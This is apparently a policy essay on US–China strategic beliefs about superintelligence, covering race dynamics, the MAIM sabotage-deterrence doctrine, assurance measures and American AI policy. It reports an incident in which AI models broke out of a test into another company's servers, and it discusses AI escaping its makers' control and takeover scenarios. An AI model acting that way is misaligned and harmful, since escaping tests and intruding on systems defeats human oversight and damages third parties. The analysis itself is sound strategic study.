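*Qiushi*'s website had already run a commentary on AI getting out of control in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of complete loss of control and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, then wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. But Zhong rejected any refusal to develop AI, and blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and its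 low attention to safety.

Five days earlier the same *Qiushi* website had published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on a speech by Xi Jinping, who said that AI should be a swift horse that runs both fast and steadily. The commentary lists the risks as biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries, and does not mention superintelligence. In June the site had republished *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* by Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026), who called AI a new "production tool" and an extension of human abilities rather than another mind. Yang thought that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. The Party would seem to belong to the replacement camp to someone who had read only Yang, but close to the extinction camp to someone who had read only the November article.

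Chinese scientists who worry about superintelligence can say so in prominent places. The AI researcher Zeng Yi told People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the Party's main newspaper, that the current way of training AI on human feedback may well fail for superintelligence. He said that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He thought it better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into a danger it could not recover from. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version of the interview, carried a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. At a forum in Beijing in July, Zeng went further and said that AI had always posed a risk of replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to the news site Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

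Others regard the fear as foreign. In the September newspaper commentary *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, Yu Yongjie (于永杰, 2026) wrote that people in the West are more anxious about AI than people in the East. Yu's explanation was that Americans expect companies to use a powerful technology for themselves with nobody to stop them, while Chinese people trust the state to correct anything that threatens the public good. Somebody who reasons this way could agree with every technical claim about how AI systems escape control and still feel safe in China.

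### Expecting AGI without expecting superintelligence

Leaders of Chinese laboratories talk openly about AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they increasingly believe in AI that matches people but not in AI that far surpasses them.

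*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, supports part of this impression. It finds that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but that they generally don't expect the rapid, software-only intelligence explosion that many people in Silicon Valley do. If so, an engineer in Beijing and one in San Francisco could both say they are working on self-improving AI and expect quite different results from it.

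It isn't clear whether this combination of beliefs makes a rival safer. Doubting that a small lead will grow favours restraint. In the RAND example, narrowing the gap between winning and losing from 8 to 2 cuts the gain from accelerating, G, from 1.6 to 0.4. But someone who doubts that AI will far exceed human ability also has less reason to fear losing control of it, which lowers c. A company or government that puts c at 0.5 would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, while one that puts it at 0.3 would race. American analysts would need to know both beliefs, and they can't infer either from the label "AGI-pilled".

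Chinese leaders may also have a quite different fear, that AI will weaken the Party's rule. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence agency, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A government with this fear has good reason to supervise its own laboratories closely, but much less reason to limit its progress relative to America's. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a speech in which Xi says that AI must "always" remain "under human control". His words could equally express a fear of rogue superintelligence or a fear that chatbots will spread dissent.

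### What published statements can show

Chinese policy doesn't come only from the country's leaders. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws on Sheehan's account of a "world of ideas" in which scholars and scientists help to inspire and shape policy, and notes that officials in Beijing don't fully control Chinese companies. Statements by Zeng or an engineer at Tencent therefore suggest which ideas officials hear, but don't show which ones the leaders have accepted.

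An article in *Qiushi* carries more weight, because its editors answer to the Party. Its publication shows at least that the Party allows its members to discuss extinction by AI as a serious possibility. The Soviet leadership did not allow such discussion of nuclear war in 1955, when Malenkov's colleagues condemned his warning. But China's leadership may tolerate a view without sharing it, and the essays by Zhong and Yang show that Party outlets publish several different views.

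The November article appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so American officials might suspect that it was meant to make China look cautious or to encourage America to slow down. But *Qiushi* is published in Chinese, mainly for Party members, and a message for Washington would more naturally have gone through diplomats or an English-language newspaper. The article also doesn't call for a slowdown, and someone trying to talk a rival into a pause would probably have asked for one.

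Actions that involve a sacrifice would be better evidence than words. If Beijing made its laboratories delay a valuable model because it was unsafe, foreigners could infer that someone in power was worried. The measures that ChinaTalk describes are harder to interpret. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A government might do that because it thinks the models are dangerous, or because it wants to keep an advantage to itself.

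Chinese officials have much the same difficulty with America. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A reader in Beijing has to guess which of these statements better predicts what America will do. Yu's commentary shows that Chinese readers know Americans are divided. It describes company executives asking for time to work on safety, and Trump and the head of Nvidia refusing to stop an industry over predictions they consider unscientific.

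Vocabulary adds to the confusion. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so an American document that uses the phrase may be about nothing more than a chatbot. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded politely. The Chinese commentator Mei Yang (梅阳, 2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, took the change as a sign that America was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who objected that a new name would not solve AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Rubinstein's game accounts for messages that fail to arrive, but not for a message like this one, which two readers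 received and interpreted differently.

### Did the race begin as an American story?

In an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and profit from competitive policies.

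There is good evidence that some Washington policymakers see AGI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire it. An essay in the newsletter Personal Learnings describes a "race to the bomb" logic among policymakers in Washington, but its writer thinks Beijing seems not to care about a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. However, they are judging only China's public behaviour, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

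Other evidence suggests that some Chinese companies and state-funded institutes are pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence, and cite a report that its chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring their own routes to AGI, including embodied AI, alongside the large language models that dominate in America. ChinaTalk points out that the current Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a separate track from general-purpose large models. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. "General-purpose AI" was a safe translation when Beijing used the term in a 2017 plan, but the distinction in the current plan makes that translation hard to defend.

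These facts show that Chinese companies and the Chinese state want AGI, but not that either expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance over other countries, which is the belief Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian recommends asking what someone means by "AGI", and whom they mean by "China", before asking whether China believes in it. She describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where the term is just a business buzzword. Most of the evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim also dates from 2025 and 2026, whereas the claim is about how the story began. The story seems to have gone well beyond the evidence when Americans first told it, and to be closer to the truth now.

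The belief that America and China are racing may be closer to the truth partly because people held it. The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour and withdraw their money. A race could begin in the same way. Suppose America and China both put the harm from racing at 3, and China would hold back if America did. America wrongly thinks there is only a 40% chance of that, so it accelerates, and China then does better by accelerating too. American analysts see China racing and conclude that they were right all along. They could not learn from anything they observe afterwards that China had been willing to wait.

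Some of these steps have already happened. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* traces America's tighter chip controls of 2023, and a further rule in January 2025, to the hope of beating China to a superintelligence that seemed only a few years away. Chinese writers have since begun to describe America as the country that is racing. The People's Daily interviewer tells Zeng that some developed countries are pursuing superintelligence at full speed. Yang's essay argues that the foreign blockade, combined with demand at home, can push China to find its own path in AI.

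The last step, in which China races for superintelligence because America does, is less well documented. China wanted to make its own chips before the export controls, and the path Yang describes leads mainly to AI for factories and scientific research. Washington has not consistently acted as if the story were true either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues therefore warn of a future danger, that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold.

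## Deterring a rival from building superintelligence

A government that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence might use force to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to threaten this, and they designed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) so that such threats would keep the peace. They reason that a state should be alarmed whether or not its rival can control a vastly more powerful AI, because a rival that controls one can dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control endangers everyone, including itself. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none will dare try to dominate the others.

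The threatened responses start with covert interference and escalate to attacks on physical facilities only if milder measures fail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can carry out these threats because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security. To keep the threats orderly, they want states to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like escalation.

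Under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, but under MAIM it acts before its rival builds superintelligence. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state has reason to act early because the loser of the race cannot retaliate, so waiting could be fatal.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang originally said that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. They were more cautious in a TIME article, where they expected it to become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility". A government that has not recognized the possibility will not make the threat or expect to receive it.

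### Delaney's three premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and estimates how likely each is. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the rival that might resort to sabotage.

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
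3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

Delaney uses "disempowered" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. The first premise concerns what China will expect, so it could be true even if James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect China, or false even if an American superintelligence would crush China. Delaney thinks China's expectation will probably be accurate, because Chinese intelligence is capable and American laboratories are poorly protected. But a spy could learn what a laboratory has built without learning how it will affect the balance of power. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

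Even if China's leaders were certain of the first premise, the total would rise only from 25% to 36%. They would still have to decide that sabotage was worth the risk, and American leaders would have to believe that China was not bluffing. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so Washington might ignore a serious one.

The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, the chance of a dangerous confrontation is not far below the chance that MAIM works as intended.

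### How the threat looks to believers and sceptics

A rival has to be fairly sure that it is about to be dominated before sabotage makes sense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that domination would do it 100 units of harm, that sabotage would prevent this half the time, and that the risk of retaliation would add 30 units of harm on average. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the rival puts the chance of domination above 60%, since 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. If sabotage worked 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

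A sceptical rival is below either threshold and makes no threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, stress that a government would need to be very confident of the danger before it risked war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. If so, MAIM does not yet describe the world, because one of the two main powers has no reason to make threats. This is good for peace if the sceptics are right, but if they are wrong, the United States could gain a decisive advantage before China reacted. Delaney expects the transition to take long enough for China to notice, but a government that changed its mind late would have little time to issue warnings before it had to choose between attacking and giving up.

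Now suppose that the leader is the sceptic and its rival expects to be dominated. American officials who regard AI as an ordinary technology would see a data centre as commercial property, and sabotage as an unprovoked attack on their economy. Current norms would support them. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments accept AI training as normal and regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Delaney adds that the victim may also see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended, because AI is closely tied to economic and military power.

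In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one behaving coercively. Their reply will persuade only readers who already think the rival's project is a bid for dominance, and an official who thinks the project will just produce a better chatbot will agree with the RAND commentary.

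A sceptical leader does have less to lose by giving way. Let V be what the leader expects to gain by finishing its project, K what it would lose from a successful attack in addition to the project itself, and s the chance that such an attack stops it. The leader does better to give up if

s > V / (V + K).

If K is 20, a sceptical leader that puts V at 5 gives up once the chance of successful sabotage passes 20%. A leader that expects to dominate the world, and puts V at 100, continues until the chance reaches 83%. The sceptic might therefore readily give up superintelligence alone. But if the rival demanded an end to all large-scale AI training, V would include the profits from ordinary AI, and the sceptic could resist as stubbornly as a believer.

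When both governments expect superintelligence to bring dominance, the side being threatened can at least understand why, and the two can bargain. Delaney thinks an outcome in which both countries survive as great powers would satisfy most American objectives, so a deal would offer large gains. He also expects that a China frightened enough to attack would accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

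But the belief that makes the rival's threat credible also gives the leading state a reason to gamble. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, protects its AI projects and hides their progress. They call it risky, but it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. Rehman and his co-authors saw a related weakness, which Mazarr restates: a state that reaches superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. A leading state that believes this may respond to the threat by hurrying.

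A rival is harder to placate if it expects the builders of a superintelligence to lose control of it. If Chinese leaders thought an American superintelligence would escape its makers' control, American promises to share its benefits or leave China alone would not reassure them, even if sincere, because the Americans would no longer be in charge. Delaney notes that a takeover by AI would be no better for China than American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja think even America's allies would have good reason for alarm. These governments would want the builders to stop the project or prove they could control the superintelligence.

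How a rival treats its own AI laboratories is some evidence of what it fears. A Chinese government worried mainly about American dominance would gain from sabotaging American AI while speeding up its own, but one worried that nobody can control superintelligence would not, because a Chinese system could escape as easily as an American one. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while racing ahead itself, but to accept a joint slowdown more readily if China also restrains its own development. This evidence is imperfect, because a government that fears loss of control might still race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

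### What would count as crossing the line

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and doubt that MAIM has them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of these doubts directly or in passing.

| What helped MAD | The difficulty for MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear line | AI progress comes in small steps | Fully automated AI research can serve as a line |
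| Each side can see an attack coming | A state may hide its AI, or outsiders may misjudge it | Data centres are conspicuous and laboratories are easy to spy on |
| Each side knows who attacked | Victims may be unable to trace an AI-enabled attack | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Forces for retaliation survive | AI might disable them | MAIM relies on acting first and does not need retaliation |
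| Retaliation succeeds | A state can rebuild or move its data centres | Protecting a project takes money and time away from research |
| Weapons stay under control | AI may not | This gives other states a further reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Few governments think this way yet | Norms can change, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Research in which AI merely assists people would not cross it. However, Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and people's share of the work could shrink gradually. Delaney calls this salami-slicing. If a state takes only small steps, its rival never has an obvious occasion to object.

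He and the defenders of MAIM both respond that a vague threat can still deter. No one has spelled out what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that NATO would never fire. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

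These examples show that a state can be deterred without knowing exactly where the line is. But a Russian pilot knows that NATO objects to incursions, and hackers know why a country would be furious about losing its electricity. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy might not realise that automating AI research could provoke anyone, which is a much bigger problem for deterrence than ambiguity about where the line is.

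Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if communication fails, early and limited sabotage will show the other side that it has crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that sabotage deters even when nobody can trace it. If engineers blame a failed training run on faulty equipment, their government won't learn from it that China objects. To send a warning, the saboteur must let the victim know who did it and why, which raises the risk of retaliation.

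There may also be too little time for warnings. David Abecassis, who examined the conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), argued that an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report his argument, reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if the time proved shorter.

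### Acting on poor intelligence

Jason Ross Arnold's commentary in AI Frontiers doubts that states could tell how close a rival was to building superintelligence. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm might matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Research may also be spread across many laboratories and may advance in bursts too quick for spies to follow.

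Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and set off an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. A government may also expect sabotage at any moment if it thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence, and that fear could push it to attack first.

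Two governments with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose an intelligence agency would raise the alarm 80% of the time if a rival were about to gain dominance and 10% of the time if it were not. After an alarm, a government that had put the chance of dominance at 5% should put it at about 30%, while one that had put it at 30% should put it at about 77%. If both used the earlier threshold of 60% for sabotage, the second would act and the first would wait. A leader predicting how a rival will react to a new data centre therefore needs to know the rival's prior beliefs as well as what its spies can see.

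Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack a dangerous project with or without a written doctrine, and that MAIM's talks and inspections should reduce the chance of a mistake. Rehman and his co-authors expected the doctrine to make matters worse. In a passage Mazarr quotes, they warned that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

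Hendrycks and Khoja seem right that the temptation would exist anyway. But an announced threat of sabotage also gives the leader a reason to conceal its work, which makes it harder for rivals to monitor. Inspections would help, but the inspected state has to agree to them. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, so that stability would depend partly on an agreement that threats alone cannot produce.

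The RAND critics also doubt that the punishment would deter. They argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. K in the formula above is therefore close to zero, so the leader should carry on even if sabotage is very likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state defying its rivals would have to spend heavily on protection and would face increasingly severe interventions. Severe interventions raise K, but they also make war more likely, and Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

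Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might do so again to avoid a decisive disadvantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The threat therefore becomes more believable as the danger becomes more obvious, so it may not be believable early enough to influence the years of investment before that point.

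*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) presents MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI among technologists. If the deterrence specialists who advise governments share this view, officials may not take a threat based on MAIM seriously.

Even if deterrence succeeded, its success might be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently. It warns that once projects could resist hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect deterrence to work permanently either. They hope it will hold off the conflict for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

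### Promising not to use an advantage

Deterrence also requires assurance. A state has little reason to give in to a threat if it expects to suffer just as much after giving in. The leader can also make an attack less likely by convincing its rival that losing the race would not be fatal. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this is possible, because states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of earning that trust, and examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival.

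One obstacle is that a promise made today must still bind a country after it becomes much more powerful. Economic penalties that seem large now might be trivial to a state that AI had made enormously rich. The political scientist Robert Powell has shown that expected shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides have all the facts, so perfect agreement about superintelligence would not solve this problem. A second obstacle is that intentions change. Chinese leaders might believe the current American president and still worry about the next one, or about how the same president would behave once dominance came within reach.

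Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much. Such a signal normally works when a peaceful state is willing to pay more for it than an aggressive state pretending to be peaceful. But both want to avoid being attacked before their AI is ready, and the aggressive state has more to gain because it also hopes to dominate the others, so it will pay whatever the peaceful state pays and then break its word.

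A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking it damages a state's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become much more powerful than they were. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would still hurt. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its adversary.

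The strongest guarantee would make an attack impossible. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and both Delaney and Patell and Guest suggest writing such a rule into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. No one yet knows how to make an AI system follow such a rule reliably. China would also need to know that nobody had secretly removed the rule or hidden a system that lacked it. The promise would have to cover private companies too. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

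Assurance is easier when the rival is unsure about superintelligence. In the earlier case, China resorts to sabotage if it puts its chance of being dominated above about 33%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will wait only if it puts the chance that the United States would use that advantage to dominate it below about 33%. But if China is only 70% sure that such an advantage is possible, and 70% sure that the United States would get it if so, it puts the chance of an American advantage at 49%. It will then wait unless it puts the chance of hostile use above 68%. Patell and Guest think some uncertainty of this kind is realistic, and that several weak assurances together might be enough. Assurance could also be temporary if China expected to catch up.

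Delaney gives China another reason to discount the danger. Even a dominant United States might decide that crushing China was not worth it, because a confrontation would divert resources from rapid growth at home and a few surviving Chinese nuclear weapons could still destroy American cities.

However, a measure that reduces one fear can create another. If Washington announced new limits on AI-designed weapons, a Chinese official who had never taken such weapons seriously might conclude that they would soon exist. Patell and Guest recognise this danger in some of their own proposals. They also consider AI systems that would refuse to help build any successor that did not respect other countries' sovereignty as they did. That might reassure a government afraid of American dominance, but it would mean deliberately making AI harder to modify, and many researchers think keeping an AI safe requires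 being able to modify its goals. A government afraid of losing control of AI could therefore find this guarantee more frightening than the promise it replaced.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative without the threats, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other's progress, avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against any dangers AI made possible. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, and MAIM would make first strikes a permanent policy.

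*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making America's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could avoid disaster however AGI arrives.

One clear advantage of resilience over deterrence is that it doesn't depend on what the rival believes. A well-defended power grid helps against a government that expects superintelligence next year, a government that dismisses the idea, and a terrorist with no view on it. Resilience offers less protection against a superintelligence that escapes from a domestic laboratory, although Mazarr counts work on keeping AI under control as part of resilience.

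Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack depends more on what governments believe. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and to be strong in some fields and weak in others, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. A government that agreed with him could easily keep the promise, but one that expected a sudden and permanent defeat would have a strong reason to break it. Mazarr admits that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he thinks gradual progress will be obvious enough to calm both sides. That may be too optimistic when leaders disagree about what progress so far means.

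The two strategies also clash over protection. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain from attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to leave their AI projects visible and vulnerable. If a rival rejected talks and transparency and then hardened its projects, they would take that as ample confirmation of belligerent intentions. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing thought in terms of MAIM, Beijing could mistake defences meant to deter an attack for preparations to win a war.

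## National strategy when officials disagree among themselves

A national strategy is coherent when its measures are based on the same view of the danger. If the first country with superintelligence will dominate the rest, it makes sense to both guard laboratories against spies and deny rivals advanced chips. Training workers, putting AI into hospitals and selling chips abroad make sense together if AI will spread as electricity did. A government that combines the two approaches may do worse than one that follows either, because its trade officials will allow chip exports that help rivals catch up while its security officials spend money to prevent that.

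People's policy advice does seem to follow their beliefs about AGI closely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how Washington should respond to the development of AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only if it bypassed its traditional processes. Officials who disagree use those same processes to object, so a divided government will find this response especially hard to agree on.

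### What American policy implies about AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The wording fits the dominance doctrine because it implies that one concentrated effort can obtain AGI and that it matters who gets it first. But a month later Katzke and Futerman observed that such thinking had not yet influenced military and industrial policy much. The prevailing view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

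The AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses rhetoric like the commission's, but its recommendations are closer to that general view. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the plan's claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan makes 103 recommendations, and agencies have responded with requests for information, model evaluations, standards and grants. A government that expected a single project to settle the contest within a few years would probably have concentrated its efforts more. Also in July 2025, Trump signed an order that uses federal financing to promote American AI abroad, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Selling AI widely makes much more sense if influence comes from having customers than if advanced AI is a decisive weapon.

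The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), begins with a "race for global technology dominance". However, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) explains that the mission's purpose is to speed up science by combining the national laboratories' researchers, supercomputers and data. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could support all of this.

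Official concern about dangerous models grew in 2026. In May the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models before release, if their developers volunteer them. The requested access period fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the final order, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. Less than two weeks before signing, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes the delay to industry objections,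 including those of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI.

A voluntary one-month safety review offers very little protection against a model that could escape its developers, and it is a needless delay if AI is an ordinary product. It may be about right if the concern is the more modest one that criminals will use a new model to break into computer systems, because it gives defenders some time to fix their software. The order was mainly about cybersecurity, so its drafters may have had this in mind. But a foreign government trying to work out what American officials believe would have seen Trump abolish one safety review in January 2025 and create a similar one 17 months later.

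On September 29, 2026, after a series of alarming safety failures, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including external checks and independent board-level supervision, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said it was only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as an accomplishment and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also supported a rapid expansion of data centres at the event.

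The accord implies that advanced AI can do serious harm and that its developers can manage the risk. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they face no penalty for missing the dates. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control would want much more, but someone who sees AI as an ordinary business might find these steps reasonable, since companies already hire auditors to check their accounts.

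The new task force overseeing this work includes the director of national intelligence, the head of the consumer protection agency and an undersecretary of defence, according to *US taskforce aims to regulate renamed AI* (Gibson, 2026). These officials answer for different dangers, so they could easily disagree about which matters most. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and part of its job is to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Yet *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

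Trump's remarks fit more than one doctrine. His slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" fits dominance. Many adherents of replacement would agree with his prediction that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. On December 4 he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That hints at a worry about control, but a president could say the same about any risky technology.

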